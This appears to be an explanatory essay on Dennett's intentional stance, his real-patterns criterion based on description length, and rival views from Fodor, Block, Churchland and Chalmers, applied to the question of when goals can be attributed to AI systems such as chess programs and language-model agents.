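# The intentional stance, real patterns and the level at which goals are attributed

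## What does it mean to treat a system as an agent?

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as an agent that has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) developed the idea over several decades. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he used the term "intentional system" for anything whose performance this method predicts and explains, regardless of its internal workings. People and most animals easily qualify, and many machines do to some extent. Philosophers use "intentional" to describe states that are about something, such as a belief about the weather, so the term covers much more than doing things on purpose.

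### One chess computer, three predictions

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with a chess-playing computer. Suppose the computer's opponent wants to know its next move.

Someone playing chess against a computer could predict its reply from its physics, an approach Dennett called the physical stance. If she knew the state of every component and the laws of nature, she could trace the energy from her move through the circuits to the printed reply. This would work in principle, but it would be absurd to try because there are too many variables for anyone to calculate.

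Someone trying to predict what a computer will do could get hold of its program and follow the instructions by hand. This is the design stance, which predicts a system's behavior from what its makers built it to do, assuming that each part does its job. She could treat the parts as routines that generate strategies and test their consequences, as circuits that multiply and divide, or as single transistors. She doesn't need to know what the parts are made of. Almost anyone can look at the outside of an alarm clock and predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

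Someone playing chess against a computer takes the intentional stance when she looks at the board, asks what a good player would do in the computer's place, and expects that move. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the opponent's best hope. He saw no conflict between the three stances. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when improving it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

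### The recipe

Ten years later Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the method in four steps. The observer decides to treat the object as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer works out what desires it ought to have on the same basis, and finally predicts that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

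Treating a system as an agent can make its behavior easy to predict. Suppose a mouse can see a cat waiting at a hole on its left and some cheese at a hole on its right. It ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. We can therefore predict that it will go right, without having run mice through mazes.

Dennett's recipe depends on which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, and he gave rules for working these out. The predictor assumes the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The restriction to interests is needed because a person in a crowded room could easily learn the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers, but normally has no belief about it. False beliefs need a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. A man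 who wrongly believes something because Jones told him so is right that Jones told him and that Jones is no fool. For desires, the predictor starts with a basic list (survival, food, comfort, the absence of pain and so on) and adds whatever the system takes to be a means to those ends. The predictor also assumes perfect rationality at first and revises downward as the evidence comes in.

The intentional stance can seem circular, because the predictor infers beliefs from behaviour by assuming certain desires, and infers desires from the same behaviour by assuming certain beliefs. Dennett accepted that the two depend on each other, but he constrained both by the creature's basic needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. He also noticed that when such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the agent lacked some information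 or that they misjudged how much it valued each goal, and only later doubt that it is rational. That is often reasonable, but it makes it easy to keep a bad theory by adjusting the attributed beliefs and goals.

Dennett used a lectern to illustrate the worry that everything would count as an intentional system. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, and the lectern does. Dennett replied that this description adds no predictive power. Everybody already knew the lectern would do nothing, and he had chosen the belief and desire to fit.

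### What each stance costs

The physical stance requires the most information and calculation but the fewest assumptions, and it is the only one of the three that can predict a breakdown. The design stance requires far less information and calculation, but it fails whenever the system does not work as its makers intended. For example, the behavior of an alarm clock full of liquid helium can only be predicted from the physical stance.

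The intentional stance takes even less effort, but it is riskier. The chess player now assumes both that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so a flaw in the program will make her prediction wrong even when nothing has broken. She can also be wrong about what information the machine has. Its best move may depend, for instance, on whether it has data on her weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. Or she may play too badly to find the move it will make. Against a program much stronger than any human player, she can be almost certain that it will win but have very little idea of its next move.

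The intentional stance generally lets us narrow down what an agent will do without predicting the exact action. Dennett reckoned that a typical chess position has very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. The stance lets us pick out those half dozen, but often not choose among them. Similarly, we can't use it to predict a stock trader's exact orders, though it may make us very confident that he won't buy shares in utilities today. Dennett saw this as a strength, because a prediction that ignores the details still holds when they change, so a predictor can chain many such predictions together.

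In 1971 Dennett sidestepped the question of whether a chess computer that can be predicted this way really has beliefs and desires. His definition required only that people can predict the system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he did not mind if they preferred to call these "belief-analogues". By 1981 he was claiming that any system the strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense of the word. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to credit it with wanting a warm room, and critics could say that a clever enough observer wouldn't need to credit people with wants either. Dennett answered that observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. On that view agency comes in degrees. The online essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies this to AI and argues that it is more useful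 to ask how much sense it makes to treat a system as an agent than whether it is one.

### Utility, coherence and description length

The recipe is imprecise about how to weigh conflicting goals. A chess player wants checkmate, extra pieces and a safe king, and sometimes has to choose between them. Dennett wrote only of a weighted hierarchy of goals. Decision theorists make the weighing exact with a *utility function*, which assigns numbers to outcomes such that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected number. The expected number is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose someone's numbers are 10 for an apple, 6 for a pear and 0 for nothing. If she can have either a pear for certain or a coin toss that wins an apple or nothing, she takes the pear, because the toss is worth only 5. The numbers summarise her choices, and she need not feel them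 or calculate with them. Doubling them all would not change what she chooses.

Choices are *coherent* when one utility function fits all of them. Someone who takes apples over pears, pears over plums and apples over plums is coherent, because utilities of 3 for apples, 2 for pears and 1 for plums fit all three choices. If she instead took plums over apples, her first two choices would still require apples to have a higher utility than pears and pears a higher utility than plums. Apples would then need a higher utility than plums, but her third choice would require the opposite. No utility function can therefore fit a cycle of preferences.

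Coherence is a weaker compliment than it sounds. The lectern, which stays put every time, never contradicts itself.

*Description length* gives a way to penalize the kind of tailoring that the lectern needed. It is the number of bits needed to state a model and then to state the data with the model's help. One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so five bits pick out one item from 32. Suppose the chess computer makes 40 moves in a game and always has 32 legal moves to choose from. Listing its moves takes 40 × 5 = 200 bits. If it always chooses one of the eight moves that a decent player would consider, recording each move takes only three bits, or 120 in all. But the record must also include the model, meaning the computer's goal and a method for finding the eight moves, and this probably takes more than the 80 bits saved. Over a thousand games, the saving would be 80,000 bits and the model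 would still be stated only once, though each move outside the eight would take extra bits because the record has to mark it as an exception. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) based his test for whether a pattern is real on savings of this kind.

### Three things that "level" can mean

Arguments about whether a system has goals often turn on the right level of description, and people use that phrase for quite different things.

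The level at which goals are attributed can refer to the level of option description, which is how finely the options are told apart. A commuter walks to work on Monday and takes the bus on Tuesday, although she could have done either on both days. If her options are simply "walk" and "bus", no single utility function fits her choices unless she is indifferent between the two. If Monday was dry and Tuesday was wet, and the options include the weather, one utility function can fit both choices, even though nothing about the commuter has changed.

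The level of composition concerns whether a description is of a whole or one of its parts. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who studied vision, pointed out that nobody describes the temperature and pressure of a gas in a bottle by writing an equation for each particle. The gas has its own description, and the physicist's job is to show that it is consistent with the description of the particles. An ant colony and its ants raise the same issue, along with the question of whether the colony could have a goal that no ant has.

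Marr distinguished what a system computes from how it computes it. His example was a supermarket cash register. At the *computational level*, we ask what the machine does and why. It adds, and Marr derived this from how shopping should work: buying nothing should cost nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles should affect the bill, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The example illustrates this style of explanation, although these conditions do not strictly define addition, as Marr claimed they do, because a register that went back to zero on reaching 100 dollars would also meet them.

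At the *algorithmic level*, the question is how the machine represents the numbers and what procedure it applies to them. It might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry. A register that worked in binary would do the same sum differently. Marr's remaining level is the hardware, and here too there is plenty of freedom: a child with a pencil may follow the same procedure as the register's transistors. (Marr and Poggio, in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, had earlier counted four levels, with an extra one for the mechanisms to which an algorithm commits itself.)

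The computational and algorithmic levels both describe the entire cash register, so moving from the first to the second does not mean moving from a whole to its parts. The difference between the levels matters because two procedures for the same task tend to fail in different ways under strain. Marr reported that he and Tomaso Poggio had proposed two successive algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for how the brain combines the images from the two eyes. Experiments on human perception counted against the first and favoured the second.

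Dennett's stances correspond roughly to Marr's levels. The intentional stance is closest to the computational level, since both describe what a system is trying to achieve and leave the mechanism open. But the mechanism can affect whether goals can be attributed at that level, because a procedure full of shortcuts may produce choices that fit no utility function. Defenders of resource rationality reply that such a procedure can still make the best use of limited time and memory. In that case, it is not obvious which level of description gives the system's goals.

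The commuter and the ant colony raise the same difficulty. Can a system be coherent at one level and incoherent at another, or must one of the two descriptions be wrong? If both are right, is the one that better predicts the system's behaviour the one that counts when people say the system has goals?

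## When is a pattern real, and are goals such patterns?

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argued that two people can describe the same thing in different ways and both be right. He started with six pictures of dots, which are much simpler than a mind, to work out when a pattern is really there in the data. He then asked whether beliefs and goals pass the same test. He didn't claim to prove that they do, but he thought his view of beliefs was quite possibly right because a parallel view was demonstrably right about simpler things.

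### Six frames of dots

Each picture, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, a program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, making five black squares separated by white gaps. Dennett named this pattern "bar code". He also had the program print some dots in the wrong color at random. According to *Emergence* (Bedau and Humphreys 2008), an anthology that includes the paper, the share of wrong dots was 1% in frame D, 10% in B, 25% in both A and C, 33% in E and 50% in F. The squares are obvious in D. Nobody can see them in F, because a dot there is as likely to be black in a gap as in a square.

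A sender can send one of these frames by giving the color of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. Dennett called this the bit map, and it works for every possible picture, including pure static. Alternatively, the sender can state the bar-code rule and list the dots that break it.

Naming one dot out of 900 takes about ten bits, so listing the nine or so wrong dots in frame D takes about 90 bits. Frame B has about 90 wrong dots, and listing them takes about 900 bits, which is no better than the bit map. A list wastes bits because it gives the wrong dots in a particular order, which the receiver doesn't need. It is more efficient to number every possible set of wrong dots and send only the number. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the best code needs about 900 × H(*p*) bits on average, where H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For frame D, *p* = 0.01 and H(*p*)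 is about 0.08, which gives about 70 bits. Dennett didn't publish these figures, but they follow from his noise rates.

| Frame | Wrong dots | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | about 70 | about 830 |
| B | 10% | about 420 | about 480 |
| A and C | 25% | about 730 | about 170 |
| E | 33% | about 820 | about 80 |
| F | 50% | 900 | 0 |

The description is shorter than the bit map only if the rule takes fewer bits than the last column shows. The 28 characters of "ten black, ten white, repeat" take 224 bits at the usual eight bits per character, which is short enough for D and B but too long for the other frames. A code designed for striped pictures could give the width of the stripes and the first color in about eight bits, and then A, C and E would pass as well. So whether a single very noisy frame contains bar code can depend on the language in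 which the sender states the rule. The choice of language matters less when there is more data. Dennett described a frame as a window on an indefinitely larger world of data, and ten frames as noisy as A would leave about 1,700 bits for a rule that the sender states only once, though frames as noisy as F would still fail, however short the rule.

A sender might try to cheat by naming each frame with a letter and sending only the letter. Dennett answered that a fair system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and there are so many that a name can be as long as the bit map itself.

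Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it. He took the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who called a series of numbers random if the shortest program that produces it is about as long as the series. So a pattern can exist without anyone noticing it. If someone writes out frame B in hexadecimal, with one digit for every four dots, the squares disappear because runs of ten dots don't line up with groups of four. Noticing a pattern also depends on what the observer knows. Expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random. Novices find both boards equally hard to remember.

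Dennett thought that a pattern nobody could discern even in principle was close to a contradiction in terms. On his view, F does not contain bar code, even though the same program produced all six frames, because how something was produced does not determine which patterns it has. The same should hold for goals. If engineers build a robot to seek light but it wanders at random, it has no pattern of light-seeking, whatever they intended.

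### Noise, and two ways to get rich

Whether two patterns count as the same depends on how much someone cares about the exceptions. Dennett distinguished three attitudes. Someone who wants an exact copy treats A and C as different, because different dots are wrong in each. Someone who cares how much noise there is, but not where, calls both of them bar code with 25% noise. Someone who ignores the noise sees plain bar code in every frame from A to E. A copy editor goes further and removes the noise. People who say a colleague wants a promotion usually ignore the noise too, since they don't mention the days when he did nothing about it.

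Suppose the data look like frame E, and Jones and Brown are betting on the color of each new dot. Jones uses plain bar code and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones treats as noise. His rule is much more complicated, but he loses only 5% of his bets. Brown tells Jones that bar code is only an appearance and that his own pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting rich, which would be impossible if his pattern were an illusion.

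Jones may even get richer than Brown. If every bet is for a dollar at even odds, Jones makes 34 cents a bet on average and Brown makes 90 cents. But if Jones can place three bets in the time Brown takes to work out one, he makes $1.02 in that time.

For exact copying, we can choose between the two descriptions by their total length. Brown's rule gets 5% of dots wrong, and listing the exceptions in a frame takes about 260 bits, compared with about 820 for Jones's. Brown's description is therefore shorter as long as his rule is less than about 560 bits longer than Jones's. But that doesn't make Jones's pattern unreal, because over enough data his description is also shorter than the bit map.

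Dennett thought that the choice between a simple, noisy pattern and a complicated, accurate one depends on how quickly someone needs an answer, how dangerous mistakes are and how much calculation they can do. Evolution has made many of these choices for us and other animals. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater treats an ant-infested area as a single food supply, and neither is wrong about the ants. Scientists make similar choices when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's, or when they model people in a market as perfectly rational and informed.

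### From cells to a chess player

Dots on a page don't do anything, so Dennett turned to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns can move and even play chess. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each of which is on or off. Time passes in ticks. If exactly two of a cell's eight neighbors are on now, the cell will stay as it is at the next tick. If exactly three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off.

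Three cells in a horizontal line are on, and all the cells around them are off. The middle cell has two neighbors that are on, so it stays on. The cells at the ends have one each, so they go off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they come on. The line is now vertical, and at the next tick it will be horizontal again.

Anyone who applies the rule to every cell is taking the physical stance, and can predict this world's future perfectly because it has no noise and nothing is hidden.

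In Conway's Game of Life, a glider is a group of five cells that are on, and after four ticks the same shape reappears one cell down and one to the right. Cells only turn on and off, but it is natural to say that the glider has moved. Someone who thinks in terms of gliders can work out in her head that after 4,000 ticks one of them will be 1,000 cells down and 1,000 to the right. If she worked from the cells, she would have to apply the rule to the 25 cells in and around the glider at every tick, or 100,000 times in all. But if she ignores the cells, her prediction may be wrong, because stray debris can destroy a glider, as can another shape, called an eater, in four ticks.

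In principle, someone could use gliders and eaters to build a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. William Poundstone, who wrote a book about the game, calculated that a version able to copy itself would take up about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimeter wide, the screen would be three kilometers across. An observer who knew what the machine was, and which arrangements of cells stood for which symbols, could ignore the gliders and follow the symbols on the machine's tape. She would also be betting that no debris had broken the machine.

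Since this machine can run any program, it can play chess. The observer can take the intentional stance toward White and use her key to the symbols to predict which stream of gliders will signal the next move. Dennett estimated that predicting a single move cell by cell would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks, or around 10¹⁸ applications of the rule. The intentional stance lets her avoid this calculation, but it adds the risk that the program plays badly to the risk that the machine is broken.

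Someone who had never thought of looking for a chess player in the dots would not find one, however long they looked. Dennett compared the observer to a codebreaker, who has to guess an interpretation and then check whether it makes sense of the text.

The steps up from the cells differ in kind, which matters for arguments about levels. Moving from cells to gliders changes the level of composition, from parts to a whole. Moving from the Turing machine to the chess player is more like moving from Marr's algorithmic level to his computational level, because both descriptions cover the same configuration. Dennett argues for each step on the same grounds, that the predictor saves a great deal of work but makes some extra mistakes.

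### How can there be a pattern of goals?

Dennett thought that the intentional stance saves as much work in our world as in the Game of Life. You can easily predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but trying to do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals from there to his muscles would be hopeless.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs would be real only if matching structures existed in the brain, much as the program that printed the six frames contained a perfect bar code before it added noise. Dennett showed that an orderly pattern can arise in another way. He made another set of frames by scattering black dots most densely around five centers. The program then repeatedly picked a strip three dots high at random and gave all three dots the color of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges emerged, although nothing in the program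 specified where an edge should go. A close look could distinguish these frames from the originals, because the new frames more often had edges a dot or so out of place. But for many purposes it would still make sense to call them all bar code.

Natural selection could produce a pattern of beliefs and goals in a similar way. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, although no bird contains a statement of them. Dennett argued that evolution can also produce creatures whose behavior follows wise rules of thought without writing those rules in their brains.

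Several people who read a draft took Dennett to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. He replied with the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign's power to draw a crowd depends on whether passers-by understand it, so it would work differently in New York and Tokyo. Changing its meaning would make more difference than changing its color or lettering. For Dennett, finding such a predictive pattern is finding a cause, because an experimenter can vary what people believe and watch what happens.

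### Ella and her two interpreters

Dennett also imagined Jones and Brown disagreeing about a woman called Ella. Each has attributed a set of beliefs and desires to her, such as liking to talk about football on Mondays or thinking she should bring her queen out early in chess. The two sets are broadly alike but differ in places, so Jones and Brown sometimes make different predictions. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't.

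Suppose Brown and Jones each make 1,000 predictions about Ella. They are both right 850 times and both wrong 50 times. They disagree on the remaining 100, and each is right on 50 of those, so each is right 90% of the time overall. The example requires that nobody can find a pattern in which of them is right when they disagree. If Brown were always right about Ella's moods and Jones about her meals, anyone could combine the two interpretations into a better one.

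Dennett held that in such a case there may be no deeper fact that makes one set of beliefs the one Ella really has. If she kills herself, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett admitted that a close look at Ella's brain in her last moments would have favored Brown. But looking there means leaving the intentional stance for a lower one, and similar evidence would often have revealed Brown's mistakes in advance too. Examining her brain could therefore show what she was about to do without establishing which pattern described her beliefs.

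Some interpretations are still better than others. An interpreter who has to invent stranger and stranger beliefs to excuse his failed predictions is wrong. Dennett accepted that further evidence will often favor one interpretation, but denied that it always must. His example therefore shows that a tie is possible, and leaves open how common ties are. A hit rate gives the same weight to Ella's dinner and to her death, but anyone who cared about her would prefer Brown's interpretation. Dennett would call this a practical reason for using Brown's pattern. A critic could say that an interpretation that misses something so important doesn't capture what Ella was like.

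People can disagree in the same way about a machine's goals. A chess program that often loses to children could be a poor player that wants to win, or a good player that wants to keep children interested. Two observers might predict its moves equally well and still disagree about which moves were mistakes. Dennett mentioned a similar case in which two people agree about everything a device will do but disagree about which Turing machine it is, and so about when it makes errors. He thought the question of which Turing machine it really is has no answer.

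### How real is that?

Dennett thought beliefs are real in the way that centers of gravity are, a view he called mild realism. A center of gravity is a mathematical point that you can't find by taking an object apart, but physicists take it seriously because it helps them represent real forces. He contrasted it with "Dennett's lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as well defined but of no use to anyone.

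Critics have found it hard to say how realist Dennett's view is. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, asked whether a concept is justified by predicting well or by fitting a reality that exists independently of us. He concluded that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate to support realism. More recently, *Really Real Patterns* (2022) proposed a stricter test of whether a pattern is real, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having that pattern. Dennett didn't much care whether people called his view realism or instrumentalism (the view that beliefs are only useful devices for prediction), and he thought his own view was clearer than either label.

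The philosopher Donald Davidson held a similar view. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne finds in both men's writings the bold conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgments of what someone believes and desires and the truth about it. But they disagreed about what follows when two interpretations are equally good. Davidson compared such interpretations to temperature scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is also at 0 degrees Celsius, and being able to use either scale doesn't make temperature any less real. Similarly, two interpreters may use different sentences to describe the same state of mind.

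Dennett thought this analogy was flawed because Jones and Brown make different predictions about what Ella will do, whereas readings on two temperature scales support the same prediction about whether the pond will freeze. A defender of Davidson could reply that we can't predict what people will do from their beliefs and desires without a theory of how they act on them, so perhaps Jones and Brown disagree only about the theory. That may be true of some disagreements, but in the case Dennett described, they attribute substantially different beliefs to Ella, and he thought both patterns could be equally real.

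Richard Rorty, another American philosopher, was less of a realist than either. Dennett took him to hold that the pattern exists only in the eyes of beholders, and imagined him saying that people think they predict one another well because they all encourage each other to think so. Dennett asked how Rorty would then distinguish everyday psychology from astrology, which also gives its followers an elaborate system of patterns. His own answer was that nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them to others. A nautical chart is more useful than a road map of Kansas for sailing off the coast of Maine because the chart accurately shows the coast.

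Rorty urged Dennett to be more radical and stop distinguishing between real objects and ones that exist only in people's thoughts. Dennett (1993) refused in *Back from the Drawing Board*. Belgium kept much of its gold at Fort Knox, he wrote, and if somebody secretly moved it, it would go on stabilizing the economy as long as people believed it was there. But we would still want to distinguish the gold people believed in from the gold that had been moved. He also insisted there is a fact about whether Lee Harvey Oswald, President Kennedy's assassin, was in league with Jack Ruby, who shot him, even if nobody ever finds out. This is hard to square with what Dennett wrote about Ella, because being in league with someone is largely a matter of shared intentions. He could answer that a conspiracy also takes meetings and messages, which either happened or didn't.

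The philosopher Paul Churchland denied that beliefs exist, a position known as eliminative materialism. He agreed that everyday psychology predicts people remarkably well, but he expected neuroscience to find a better pattern that would replace it. Dennett called this a hunch. He argued that a detailed enough description of the brain would predict some of what the intentional stance treats as noise, but that few people would want to use it if it was hardly shorter than the bit map. He invited anyone who expected a generally better system than the intentional stance to discuss the odds with him.

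Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, thought that Dennett was unfair to Churchland. On his reading, Churchland holds that matter contains no noise, so noise in an account shows that it has departed from what is really there, and that science should aim for a complete account, however long that takes. Champagne gave the example of a text message about where somebody is. A list of all the particles in her body would be absurdly long, but the receiver could work out from it who and where she was. Nobody could work out the positions of the particles from a message saying that she was sitting in a certain room.

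Champagne nevertheless sided with Dennett, because no science works from a bit map. Newton's laws are valuable partly because they compress a long record of the planets' positions into a few lines by leaving things out. If leaving things out were enough to discredit beliefs and goals, it would discredit orbits too. This is a good reply to anyone who gives compression no weight. It doesn't rule out that neuroscientists will one day find a description of people that is both more accurate than the intentional stance and nearly as easy to use. Dennett granted that this could happen but would have bet against it.

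## Does having a goal require something inside that represents it?

Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to replace beliefs and goals with something better, whereas Jerry Fodor thought that a mature science of the mind would find beliefs and goals. In his view, people think in an inner code, the language of thought. Someone who wants a cup of tea has a sentence in that code that stands for having tea, and the sentence helps to cause her trip to the kitchen. If Fodor was right, a system that merely behaves as if it had a goal doesn't have one, however well the intentional stance predicts its behaviour.

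### Fodor's inner code

Fodor's argument, as Dennett reports it, starts from the fact that everyday psychology predicts people well but imperfectly. Fodor's explanation was that sentences in the brain exactly follow the pattern everyday psychology describes, and that slips in performance, mistakes by observers and other accidents then blur it. Dennett imagined a "syntactoscope", an instrument that reads these inner sentences by their form alone. If Fodor was right, anyone looking through it would see the pattern with less noise than people who only watch behavior.

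Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote three conditions that Fodor set in 1987 for states to count as beliefs and desires. The states must have meanings, so that it makes sense to ask whether a belief is true. They must cause things. And common-sense claims about beliefs and desires must be largely true of them, for instance that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want.

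Dennett accepted that scientists often explain noisy data in Fodor's way, but he denied that this was the only possible explanation. His second set of frames had sharp edges with no clean stripes behind them. He and Churchland suggested that language similarly makes people's states of mind look more definite than they are. A guest at a party may be a little bored, a little tired and a little worried about the last train. When someone asks, he says he wants to go home. The sentence is definite because words are discrete, and anyone who hears it will attribute a definite goal to him, but his brain need not have contained anything equally definite.

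Dennett also drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who wrote about Aristotle's account of reasoning from a goal and a belief to an action. She thought the account would generally be absurd as a description of what goes on in people's minds, but found it interesting because it describes an order that is there whenever someone acts with an intention. For example, a driver who brakes at a red light acts in line with such reasoning but rarely goes through the steps.

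Dennett thought that philosophers had neglected a kind of regularity that persists because it is good design, without anyone consulting a rule. It falls between the regularity of planets, which obey the laws of physics whether or not it does them any good, and that of a clerk, who may follow a rule by looking it up. His example was birds' wings, and a brain that keeps adjusting itself may settle into wise habits of thought in much the same way.

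This reply shows that a tidy pattern outside doesn't imply a tidier one inside. It doesn't show that there is no such inner pattern, and Dennett claimed only that Fodor had gone beyond the evidence. His frames suggest how evidence might be found, since the misplaced edges in the second set revealed how that set was made.

### The machine that looks everything up

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that seems to show inner workings do matter. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. The machine finds one that begins with everything said so far and replies with the next line. It seems intelligent to the person at the keyboard. Block thought it obvious that the machine has no intelligence, since it only retrieves what other people worked out.

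Suppose a lookup table plays chess against an opponent who always has 32 legal moves. Over 20 turns she could play in 32²⁰, or about 10³⁰, different ways, and the table must contain a reply for each. Someone fills it in by running an ordinary chess program on every case and storing the answers.

Compressing the machine's behavior doesn't reveal that it uses a table. The table has a short description because the chess program, which might take up a few million bits, generates all of it. Dennett's test requires only that such a description exist, so the pattern of trying to win is just as real in the table as in the program. The opponent can also predict both machines equally well by asking what a good player would do.

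The test leaves out the fact that the machine makes no use of the short description. It has a separate entry for each course of the game, and no entry depends on any other, so damaging one entry changes only one reply. A small change to the program, by contrast, could alter the program's play in millions of positions. Dennett could accept all this and still attribute the goal to the machine, since he held that how a frame was produced doesn't determine which patterns it has. Anyone who shares Block's intuition will say that Dennett's test is flawed because it leaves out how the moves are produced.

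A stricter test would require the mechanism, as well as the behavior, to take far fewer bits to describe than a list of everything the system would do. Block's machine fails this test, but no versatile machine that could actually be built would fail it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that storing every output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. GPT-3 could take in about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so the number of possible inputs has more than 9,600 digits, while the number of atoms has about 80. Any real system that handles such varied inputs has to exploit regularities in them.

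Many chess programs are an intermediate case. They play their first moves from a stored list, called an opening book, and start calculating when the list runs out. It would be strange to say that such a program wants to win only once it starts calculating. But its opening moves belong to a larger system that calculates, while nothing in Block's machine does.

### Enough, but perhaps not needed

A system can exploit regularities without representing each one. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that searches through possible moves and often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way of another that then threatens something. An opponent would benefit from expecting these attacks. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents a discovered attack, because its search finds each one separately. By the same reasoning, a system might reliably pursue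 a goal that no part of it represents.

Smith and colleagues take the intentional stance toward beliefs. On views like Fodor's, having a belief requires an explicit inner representation, and having that representation is enough. Smith and colleagues think the representation may be enough, but that a system can have the belief without it. They write about belief, but their argument extends fairly easily to goals.

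Some simple AI agents may have internal representations of their goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss characters that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each character has a file, written in English, of what it has observed and what it wants, and a language model uses the file to plan the character's day. One character's file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and that character invited every resident and asked them what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the characters meet all three of Fodor's conditions, with English as their language of thought. They think Dennett's view gives the same answer, because it is hard to explain why the character had all those conversations without mentioning its goal of holding the party.

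A text file can thus easily satisfy Fodor's theory, even though that theory requires the most of a system's insides. But the sentence about the party counted only because the language model acted on it. If the file had not affected what the model did, the sentence would have failed Fodor's condition that the states cause things. So even for Fodor, finding the right words inside a system isn't enough to show that it has a goal.

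### A log of a machine's thoughts

The philosopher David Chalmers wants researchers to look for goals inside AI systems without first settling this dispute. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he calls for "thought logging", or building tools that record an AI system's most relevant beliefs, goals and probabilities over time. A log of the chess computer might record the goal of winning, a belief that Black's rook is undefended, a probability of 0.7 that Black will castle, and a supposition, made to see what follows, that White gives up a knight.

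Current interpretability tools often find which concepts are active in a system. Chalmers argues that this is not enough, because a system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Researchers need to identify the whole proposition and the system's attitude to it, since believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal.

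Chalmers requires less of a representation than Fodor did, because it doesn't have to resemble a sentence. A mouse's map of its surroundings, held in its brain, would qualify. He even allows that a thermostat plausibly represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of 70. He describes his work as a version of a program David Lewis set out in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Davidson had tried to do this from Karl's behavior alone.

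A thermostat has a part that represents the target temperature, but an engineer gains almost nothing by treating it as an agent. Treating Block's chess-playing machine as an agent works perfectly, even though no part of it represents a goal. Someone who makes inner representation the test for having a goal will therefore attribute one to the thermostat, the simpler device, but not to Block's machine.

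A log would also need specific wording for each belief. Smith and colleagues imagine a man who arrives at work without his keycard and says he left it at home. They doubt that there is always a fact about whether he believes he left it on the bed, in a coat pocket, or on some flat surface or other. A tool that printed one of these would make his belief look more precise than it was, much as Dennett thinks speech does.

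Dormant goals are harder to log than active ones. Chalmers notes that sleeping people still believe that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a neural network's active attitudes would be in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its dormant attitudes in its weights, the numbers that stay fixed after training. A log of goals made only from activations would miss any goal that nothing had yet triggered.

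### Classifiers trained on activations

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had already tried to detect something like goals from activations. They began with small artificial worlds that had ten states and gave an agent four actions. A policy fixes what the agent does in each state. They chose some policies at random, and produced others by assigning random rewards to the world and computing the policy that would collect the most. They defined a policy's goal-directedness as the probability of getting it by the reward method divided by the probability of choosing it at random.

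That ratio is hard to calculate directly. But if half the policies come from each method, it equals *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a given policy came from the reward method. A classifier, a program trained on labeled examples to tell two kinds of thing apart, can estimate *p*. If the estimate is 0.8, the goal-directedness is 4. Across 10,000 such worlds, the most useful clue was whether a policy kept the agent in the same state, which reward-seeking policies did less often.

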